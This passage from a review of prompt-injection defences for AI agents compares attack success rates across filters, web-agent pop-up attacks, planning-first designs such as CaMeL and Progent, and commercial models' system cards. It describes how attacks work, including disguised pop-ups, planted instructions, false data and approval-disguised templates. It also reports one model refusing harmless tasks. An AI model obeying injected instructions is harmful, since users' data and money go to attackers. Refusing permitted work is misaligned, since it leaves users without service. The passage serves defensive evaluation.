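| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

Comparing the success rates of search attacks with and without a defence shows its contribution better than the usual comparison between static and search attacks. On Gemini with MELON, the success rate rose from 0% for static attacks to 89% for search attacks, but it also rose from 30% to 100% with no defence. PIGuard stopped the search attacks in 29% of scenarios, MELON in 11% and Spotlighting in 1%. PIGuard also reduced utility from 74% to 39%.

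Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits the results on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. With 80 scenarios, the margin of error on this 28-point gap is about 15 points either way. Spotlighting therefore seems to have helped, though the team warns that results vary a lot between runs, so the comparison needs repeating. The team expects that several parallel searches per scenario would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not run them.

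The medians cover only the scenarios that the search broke. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the reported median is 73.5 queries, but the search broke fewer than half of the 80 scenarios, so the median over all 80 would be more than 800 queries.

Some defences force attackers to use more queries but prevent few attacks. Attacks succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B in every scenario, after a median of 14 queries. They succeeded against Meta SecAlign 70B, its hardened version, in 96% of scenarios, after a median of 37 queries, although the defence was originally reported to have an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo. A developer might still want the delay.

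MELON is the only defence for which the team reports how much an attacker gains from knowing the design. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON's second, neutral run succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B by finding text that happened to work only in the real run. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the attacker learned to write text that has different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. Persistent searching therefore accounted for most of the success rate, and knowledge of the defence added 19 percentage points.

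### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

Twenty-nine combinations of scenario, defence and model appeared in both the contest and the automated test. Contestants together broke all 29, while the search program broke 20 (69%). However, up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, and the program had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, and the program broke more than the other two did. On this evidence, the program is about as good as a strong individual, and the contestants did better together partly because there were so many of them.

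The contest's own success rates count submissions rather than scenarios. For MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, while the search broke 71% to 95% of scenarios. These figures are compatible. At a success rate of 0.4% per submission, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 500 independent submissions would have about an 87% chance of including a success. The task sets also differ, since the contest's MELON figures come from a single pairing of user task and attacker's goal, and the search rates come from 80 pairings. The 0.0% is presumably a small rate rounded down, because the team reports that people beat every challenge.

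Rates per submission are also a poor way to judge a defence because they partly depend on how contestants behaved. In the PromptGuard challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the filter and 23.8% with it. Protect AI's detector appeared to make the same model, with extended reasoning, more than twice as easy to attack. The filters probably didn't help the attackers. The contest deducted points for length, so people who had found a working injection had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, each of which could count as another success. Someone who sent hundreds of failed attempts would have lowered the rate.

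A larger competition shows how much the security of ordinary agents depends on attackers not trying very hard. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. The agents had simulated tools they could misuse and written policies to follow. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's headline rate is 12.7% because it divides by user sessions rather than attempts.

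Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Indirect attacks succeeded more often in each of the three categories that included both kinds, so the mix of goals can't explain the gap. It was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. For an agent that reads strangers' text, a test in which only the user attacks will probably understate the risk.

The organisers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks to make the ART benchmark and ran them against 19 models. A single query produced between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and 10 to 100 queries produced nearly all of them in most models. Some of these models had not been in the competition, so attacks that people had developed against one model often worked on another. Zou and colleagues found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to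 attack. They did not add separate defences to the agents, so their results provide a baseline for judging defences but do not measure how well any defence works.

### Web agents that act on what they see

The attacks described so far all used text, but agents that browse the web also look at screenshots, so an attacker can target them with a pop-up on a page. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested defences for these agents in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*.

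Their pop-ups look ordinary and ask the agent to verify that it is human, sign in again or accept a permission. The harmful part is the button's destination, which appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot. An attack counts as successful only if the agent then downloads a file, types into a fake sign-in page or grants a permission. The team built 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees only the screenshot, while a browser-use agent also gets a list of the buttons and fields on the page. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

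In the adaptive version, another copy of the same small model rewrote the pop-up's text and changed the page's appearance. This model had information about how the defence worked but no access to the defence's weights. It had at most 10 tries per page, compared with the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed. The team then ran each chosen page three more times and reported only those runs, so a lucky success during the search did not raise the reported rate.

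| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard searches the screenshot for suspicious visual patterns and phrases. DeAction uses a model to check whether each proposed action fits the user's task. In-Context Defense gives the agent worked examples of refusing an injection, and WARD-2B is a trained detector.

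The paper's main figure is an average success rate of about 92% for adaptive attacks on both kinds of agent. This average is a poor measure of how much adaptation helps attackers, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. Attacks on those pages had an average success rate across all the defences of about 81% for browser-use agents and 78% for computer-use agents. Only SnapGuard, DeAction and, on one kind of agent, In-Context Defense had given much protection against them.

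SnapGuard's performance fell the most, and its good result on the fixed pages was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity, which the plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots triggered. An attacker who can change the page's background can avoid triggering this check within a few tries.

DeAction resisted attacks better on the browser-use agent, but its low attack success rate is partly due to how readily it raises alarms. It also raised them in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

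Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair one detector, WARD-2B, by training it further on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on one kind of agent and 76.7% on the other. The starting success rates in this comparison are those for the fixed pages, so the 0% seems to describe attacks of the kind the detector had trained on. A new round of adaptive attacks on the retrained detector would be a harder test.

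The adapted pages also worked on agents that the attacker had never queried. The team tested pages that had succeeded against Qwen on agents running two other open models behind the same defences, and average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on one agent and use it on another, at least among models of roughly this size.

### When the defenders run the test

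Many papers that propose a defence now include an adaptive test, and some report very low attack success rates. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model as a guard that finds and deletes injected text before the agent reads the rest. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and guard, the success rate of AgentDojo's four standard attacks fell from 54.5% to zero. The guard wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean tool results.

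The adaptive test of the PromptArmor defence used AgentVigil, a program that keeps changing attack templates and builds on the ones that succeed. AgentVigil first ran against agents without PromptArmor. At least one of the five best templates from that run worked in 70.5% of cases without the defence and in none with it. AgentVigil then ran against agents that had PromptArmor, so that it could adapt to the defence. The five best templates from this second run succeeded in 0.34% of cases.

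That is a good result, but the search may have been weak. With PromptArmor switched off, the templates supposedly adapted to it succeeded in only 37% of cases, about half the rate of the other templates. If nearly every attempt fails, a search program gets almost no feedback, and its "best" templates may be little better than random ones. AgentVigil also looks for templates that work across many scenarios, which is harder than finding one text for one scenario, as Nasr and colleagues did.

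In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacking model by reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. With a standard training method, the attacker succeeded in 5% of single attempts. The team then changed the method to keep the attacker trying varied texts when successes were rare, and to give those rare successes more weight. The rate rose to 87% with the same starting model and training data. Someone testing Meta SecAlign with the standard method would have wrongly concluded that it resists adaptive attacks.

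In these tests, models answered questions from documents. The same team also attacked tool-using agents on AgentDojo. Against GPT-4o-mini, the best fixed template succeeded in 23% of cases, while PISmith succeeded in 62% with one attempt and 78% within ten. Against GPT-5-nano, no fixed template succeeded in more than 2% of cases. PISmith reached 24% with one attempt, and 52% after the team added more varied training tasks. Some of the test cases came from the environment used for training, so these rates may be a little high.

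Yin and colleagues also tested PromptArmor and six other defences on the document tasks, protecting a 4-billion-parameter model. Every defence either stayed useful but was easy to break, or resisted attacks by blocking so much that it was no longer useful. This doesn't refute the PromptArmor paper, because Shi and colleagues had already found that the guard's size matters a great deal. On AgentDojo, an 8-billion-parameter guard missed 16% to 27% of injected text, while a 32-billion-parameter one missed almost none. Neither team ran a separate search for each scenario against PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 as the guard, which would show whether 0.34% is close to the truth.

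Shi and colleagues left out attacks that need the model's weights because most agents run on models whose weights are secret. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a weak search for attacks, since the program that Nasr and colleagues used on AgentDojo didn't need the weights either.

There is little evidence on how well combined defences work, although developers often say they would never rely on just one. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past several filters at once, but give no success rates. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a small test of an open-source collection of detectors. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks until the attacker adapted to it, and then it caught none. In a separate test, 20 attacks adapted to another detector all got past it, but the full collection caught every one. This shows that the detectors have different weaknesses,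 but not how the collection would perform against attacks adapted to all of it. Catching 20 out of 20 attacks is also compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

One simple defence held up against a long attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups in which a model held secrets and another model spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before it reached the user, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Developers can specify exactly which secrets such a filter must look for, whereas an agent's harmful actions are harder to specify because the same payment can be right for one user and theft from another.

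### Whether the attackers in these tests are too strong

One objection to these tests is that real attackers don't get 800 tries and feedback on their progress. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually can't see what the agent did with it. When the search program used by Nasr and colleagues attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer. A company might also notice hundreds of failed attacks from one account and block the account, which these tests do not simulate.

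Some evaluations assume a much weaker attacker for such reasons, or for convenience. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, draws its attacks from a fixed set, gives the attacker no feedback, and explicitly leaves adaptive attackers to other work. But several teams that build defences assume a stronger attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials. *AttriGuard* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the defence, gets 200 tries per case, and learns which tool calls the defence blocked. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes the more realistic threat as an attacker trained on the defended model.

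Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows the system and has ample computing power, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is out. Some defences, such as encryption, legitimately rely on the amount of computing an attack needs, but breaking them takes far more than a few days on rented graphics processors. The team accepts that attacks needing less computing deserve study, and that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

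These re-tests are convincing evidence against papers that claimed near-zero success rates. A defence that fails against a patient attacker isn't robust, however rare such attackers are. But the re-tests don't help a company estimate how many attacks will get through next year, because that depends heavily on the number of tries attackers get and the quality of their feedback.

The team's figures suggest that the budget of 800 queries matters less than it seems. The median successful search against PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 21 queries, so about 47% of scenarios were broken by then. The search broke about 45% within 20 queries against MELON and about 35% within 46 against PIGuard. Most searches made little progress after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker limited to 50 queries would still have broken at least a third of the scenarios against every defence tested on Gemini. The objection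 is stronger for GPT-5 Mini, where about 24% of scenarios with Spotlighting were broken after 74 queries.

Feedback is the stronger part of the objection, but attackers can often get it by practising elsewhere. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are public models, so anyone can run them and read the confidence scores. An attacker can also open an account with a commercial agent and send it poisoned e-mails from another address. The web-agent pages and the competition attacks also worked on models the attackers had not practised on, but in Hofer and colleagues' tests, text optimised on small models failed against GPT-5. A defence has an advantage if attackers can't obtain a copy or would probably be caught practising on it. Such secrecy can delay attackers, but papers should disclose when a published success rate depends on it.

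The contest is useful evidence because its participants had less information than the search program. They saw no detector scores and did not know whether a defence was present, but they still broke every challenge. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning, which an outside attacker who plants a web page could not do.

The attacks used in these tests also become outdated. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks collected in a Gray Swan contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They also tried Siren, which they describe as the only adaptive attacker that other researchers can download and reproduce, and found that it rarely succeeded even against older models. Most teams keep their attack programs private for fear of misuse, so developers often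 can't test a new defence against the strongest known attacker.

The Google DeepMind team therefore built a stronger attacker. Several groups of agents search for a working injection at the same time, share notes and copy one another's best attempts. In 100 new scenarios, this attacker could still break models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. Every model became much easier to break when the attacking agents ran on a more capable model. The attacker's goal was usually a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, which made the test easier because a model that would refuse to steal money might still make such a call. The team also switched off the safeguards that normally surround Gemini. Kurakin and colleagues still give a good reason to distrust any residual success rate reported without a date and a description of the attacker, because an unchanged defence can become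 less effective as attackers improve.

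## Defences that restrict what the agent can do

Filters and training make it less likely that an injection misdirects the agent, while execution-level defences block certain actions even when it does. The best-known of these is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL guarantees some protection against prompt injection, but not complete protection.

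### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and e-mail a summary to a colleague. CaMeL would handle this in three steps, following the account that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues give in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026):

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short Python program that finds the file, gets a summary of it and sends the summary to the colleague.
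2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A second model, which has no tools, reads any outside text. It returns a value, such as the summary, and the interpreter stores this without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and copies the labels to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against rules. One rule might forbid mailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

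Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's other mail to a stranger. The instruction may fool the second model, but that model can only return text. The attack fails however it is worded, because only one line of the program sends mail, and the planning model wrote that line, including the colleague's address, before any model opened the notes.

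The attacker can still make the summary false, a harm that CaMeL's developers explicitly leave out of scope. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a costlier case from AgentDojo's banking environment. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. As with the rent payment in Ji and colleagues' logs, the program runs exactly as written and the money goes to the attacker. A rule against paying recipients named in untrusted files would stop this, but it would also block payment of legitimate bills.

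According to Garby and colleagues, this was one of only two injections that succeeded in the CaMeL developers' own tests, and the developers class it as outside their threat model. The other was a scoring error. The agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word, which was enough to trigger AgentDojo's text-matching check.

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the central property control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls, and their order, must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Outside text can supply values to the program and affect which branches run, but it can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. CaMeL is also meant to prevent tool calls that break any rules the developer sets.

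This guarantee holds only if the user's message contains no attacker's text, the tool descriptions are honest, and someone labels every source correctly. A user can break the first condition by pasting in part of a malicious web page. Narisetty and colleagues found the labelling step under-specified in every design they compared. In one of those designs, FIDES, a value with a missing label counts as trusted.

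The interpreter must also keep track of the labels, and Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's interpreter loses them. Suppose a program changes a value only when an account balance is low. The interpreter marks the value as secret only if the change happens. When the balance is high, the value stays marked as public, although the lack of a change reveals that the balance is not low. The interpreter also treats a string as trusted after a program inserts untrusted text into it. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound.

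The design also reduces utility. CaMeL's developers report that an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with the defence and 84% without it. Narisetty and colleagues describe the 77% as a rate under attack, while *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives both figures without that condition. The protected agent also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The 7-point loss is at the low end of what other teams have measured, and Ji and colleagues found a loss of about 21 points with GPT-4o.

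### Why a zero from planning differs from a filter's zero

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their search attack because the agent chooses its tools before it reads the attacker's text, so in most of their scenarios rewording that text could not have helped the attacker. They also think such designs suit only a limited set of tasks, and recommend testing them on scenarios where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. CaMeL's absence from their list of broken defences therefore does not show that it would survive a test designed for it.

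When a filter scores zero, no attacks got through in one test. PIGuard and MELON scored zero against AgentDojo's standard template on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search then beat both in most scenarios. When the agent plans first, the zero is deduced from the program it writes. If the program has no line that sends money, the attacker can't make it send money, however many times they try. The deduction can still fail if one of its assumptions is false, and a long run of blocked attacks may not reveal that.

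How often planning first should be enough to stop an attack depends on the test cases. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairings of user task and attacker's goal in the banking environment. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a program for the user's task would not include, so planning first should stop it. In the other 47, the program already contains what the attacker needs.

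Even so, two attacks among the 97 succeeded when the team ran CaMeL without rules. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. Control-flow integrity technically held, since the program was complete before the agent read the file, but it gave no protection because the file could still trigger any tool.

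### An adaptive test of Progent

Defences that enforce rules outside the model are sometimes called out-of-band. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven of them on paper in June 2026, including CaMeL, but attacked only Progent. Progent checks permissions but does not plan in advance. In the version they tested, a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent reads tool results. Their adaptive attack template presented the attacker's action to the rule-writing model as a harmless step that someone had already approved.

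The small open model Qwen2.5-7B both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. The test combined the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal, and was run three times.

| Environment | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent, standard template | ASR, Progent, adaptive template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
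| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace results can't show whether Progent works, because the injections failed there even without a defence. In the other two environments, the percentages correspond to 17 successful attacks in 336 runs with the standard template and 13 with the adaptive one. This difference is too small to rank the two attacks, but Progent clearly protects against both.

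With Progent, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. The team did not try attacks that use only the tools Progent permits, and their company builds security products on this kind of design. Progent's developers, who attacked the rule-writing model with GPT-4o as the agent, reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, which agrees with the team's results. An attacker with hundreds of tries per scenario, like the one Nasr and colleagues used on filters, would be a much harder test.

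### When agents give instructions to other agents

In some systems, an orchestrator agent hands subtasks to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent runs CaMeL. In their example, the user wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator gets the data from a database agent, puts the summary into a sentence and sends it to a notification agent. The notification agent treats the sentence as its user's request, so its planning model reads all of it, including an instruction that an attacker planted in the database. The planning model then includes an e-mail to an outside address in its plan.

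The team also proved that, under mild assumptions, this can happen for at least one request in any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source. Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter prevents instructions from depending on anything a tool returned.

They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents. They ran each model on 949 cases with the benchmark's fixed attacks. They set no rules, so the results measure only the effect of planning first. The utility figures are for runs without an attack.

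| Model | ASR, no CaMeL | ASR, CaMeL in each agent | ASR, Multi-CaMeL | Utility, no CaMeL | Utility, CaMeL in each agent | Utility, Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
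| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

With CaMeL in each agent, nine attacks succeeded in 4,745 cases, all of them through the gap between agents. This number probably understates the weakness, because the benchmark has no attacks written to exploit that gap. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the lack of successful attacks on it with CaMeL is not evidence that CaMeL works.

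The paper's main figure is that Multi-CaMeL lowers task success by 3.2 points compared with agents that already run CaMeL separately. That figure comes from a different benchmark, AssetOpsBench, which has industrial maintenance tasks and no attacks. Compared with unprotected agents, the average loss on that benchmark is 24.8 points. On MultiAgentDojo, the figures in the table give an average loss of about 9 points compared with separate CaMeL agents and 32 points compared with unprotected ones.

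The loss also differs greatly between models, which the averages do not show. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 scored 8 points lower with Multi-CaMeL than with no protection, while GPT-4.1 scored 33 points lower. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models improve. The results broadly support this, although Claude Fable 5 still lost about 20 points on AssetOpsBench. Its scores on MultiAgentDojo were low partly because it refused harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its utility fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

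Most of the failed tasks needed a further step that became apparent only after the agent had read something. In others, the program carried on with the wrong data. In one case, with no attacker involved, the agent asked for a particular date range, received a nearby one and did not notice.

### How many tasks the rules cost

Rules reduce utility further. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. Adding rules cut the share of runs completed from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with the other. TypeGuard, a system that enforces similar rules by different means, went from completing 15 of 21 Slack tasks to completing 8. Its developers observe that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". In such tasks, as in the example of the bill in a file, the user wants the agent to act on untrusted data.

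Garby and colleagues' own system, Randori, lets the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance. It completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. Both successes came from the same attack, a payment request in a file, which worked in two of three runs with GPT-5.2. When the team removed advance approval, the share of tasks completed with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%. Advance approval therefore lets the agent complete more tasks, but leaves it open to false data wherever the planning model has approved the data's use.

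Planning is harder still for agents that operate a computer through the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model write branches for whatever might appear on the screen. The resulting programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. On the OSWorld benchmark, the design kept up to 57% of leading models' performance.

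### What remains outside the guarantee

**Manipulated data.** *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added 108 attacks to AgentDojo that plant false data instead of instructions, for example by making a message appear to come from someone the user trusts. Against an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defences, ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and false-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time.

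| Defence | ASR, false data |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| IsolateGPT | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without rules | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal rules | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

CaMeL's normal rules made almost no difference because of a bug. When the second model extracted a value from a tool's result, the value lost its "untrusted" label, so the rules did not block it. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but utility was 36.5%, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

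False data on a screen can also steer the agent into the wrong branch of its program, as Foerster and colleagues showed with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Rules help little here because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious site. The team tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but also designed attacks to get past each check. Both checks are probabilistic, so their measured success rates have the same limits as a filter's.

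**Wrong or over-broad rules.** Choi and colleagues attribute Progent's remaining 22.2% attack success rate to the difficulty of writing sound rules. Progent blocked an attack only when a rule happened to cover the value the attacker had changed. Writing good rules also takes a lot of work. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive rules for each environment.

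**Users who approve without reading.** Several designs ask the user to confirm risky steps. Narisetty and colleagues argue that people will tire of this and approve everything, but they did not measure it. Choi and colleagues showed that even an attentive user can be misled. They gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI a false record of a code review. All three asked for approval before merging the malicious code, but their explanations relied on the false record and made the merge look safe. The study did not show how often real users would approve. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Progent's developers simulated the worst case, a user who approves automatically, and still measured an ASR of 1.0% on AgentDojo. Most of the protection in that test evidently did not depend on the user's judgement.

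**Denial of service.** Control-flow integrity limits which actions an agent can take, but does not ensure that it finishes the task. Garby and colleagues proved a stronger security property for their system, but that proof does not cover whether a program finishes either. An attacker who can get untrusted text into data that a task needs could presumably trigger a rule and block the task. None of these teams tested attacks meant only to stop the agent, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Under ordinary injections, Randori's utility with GPT-5.2 fell from 75% to 65%, a difference within the margin of error. With GPT-4o, adding Progent raised utility under attack from 54.0% to 61.3%, probably because fewer injections diverted the agent from its task.

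## Success rates on commercial models

People who use an agent from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google rarely add a published defence such as CaMeL to it. They rely on the model's training and on the company's safeguards around it, such as filters on incoming text. All three companies have released attack success rates for their models, many of them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. A few outside teams have also attacked these models, and some of their success rates are far higher, partly because the teams allow many attempts per scenario.

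### What developers report

OpenAI attacks its models with GPT-Red, a language model that it trained through self-play, in which GPT-Red learns to write attacks that work while the defending models learn to block them. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Less than a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had run a human contest because they thought people were still better attackers than programs. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red also took over an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed its prices and cancelled customers' orders.

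OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. An August update reported how often GPT-Red's prompt injections succeeded against them, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Direct injections succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts on Sol.

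A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 99.79% robustness per attempt to GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%, which means the ASR fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so 0.21% is the success rate of an attacker that Astra had been trained against.

The card also reports a test in which Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its public arena for indirect prompt injections. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the attackers' goals, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Dziemian (2026) reports that in one competition in that arena, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against all of them.

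Anthropic reports attack success rates (ASRs) by setting in its cards. For a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operates a graphical interface, VentureBeat gives an ASR of 17.8% for a single attempt. Over 200 attempts, the ASR was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists an ASR of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

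The table includes a Google DeepMind study in which groups of AI agents attacked Gemini. The last column lists rates from tests in which the developer's safeguards may or may not have been on.

| Model | Published | Test | Attempts | ASR, safeguards off | ASR, safeguards on | ASR, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – | – |
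| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive | Per attempt | – | – | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive | Per attempt | – | – | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Aug 2026 | GPT-Red, indirect | Per attempt | – | – | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | GPT-Red, indirect | Per attempt | – | – | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Sept 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | – | – | 27.0% |
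| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | – | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Nov 2026 | Groups of agents | 150 | 13% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Nov 2026 | Groups of agents | 320 | 34% | – | – |

The coding rates of 2.09% and 0.41% are probably per attempt, although the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic's earlier coding results are consistent with a test of about 40 scenarios. In a test of that size, a successful attack on one scenario would give a per-scenario rate of 2.5%, which is higher than both reported rates.

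This table can't be used to rank the companies because no two of them share a test in it. It is also poor evidence about safeguards. Only one row gives rates both with and without them, and those percentages are consistent with attacks succeeding in 8 and 11 of 14 scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The figure of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol

In September 2026 OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) gives their robustness to indirect injection as 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. Cross took both numbers from a blog's analysis of the card. OpenAI shows these results only in a plot, without figures for either model in the text, so both numbers are at best someone's reading of that plot.

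The blog's figure for GPT-6 Luna is also doubtful because it conflicts with OpenAI's description of both new models as substantially more robust than their predecessors. A robustness of 95.80% means an ASR of 4.2%, which is worse than the 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Either the blog's figures are wrong or OpenAI changed the test between August and September, in which case they aren't comparable with the older ones. If the 97.13% is right and the test did not change, GPT-6 Sol's ASR of 2.87% is only a quarter lower than its predecessor's and about 14 times Astra's. Anyone choosing the cheaper model should not assume that it has Astra's resistance.

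In another test in the same card, an agent with a browsing task finds a message board full of instructions to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the improper action in 52% of the runs where it found the board, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and Astra in none.

### Zero successes against an always-on agent

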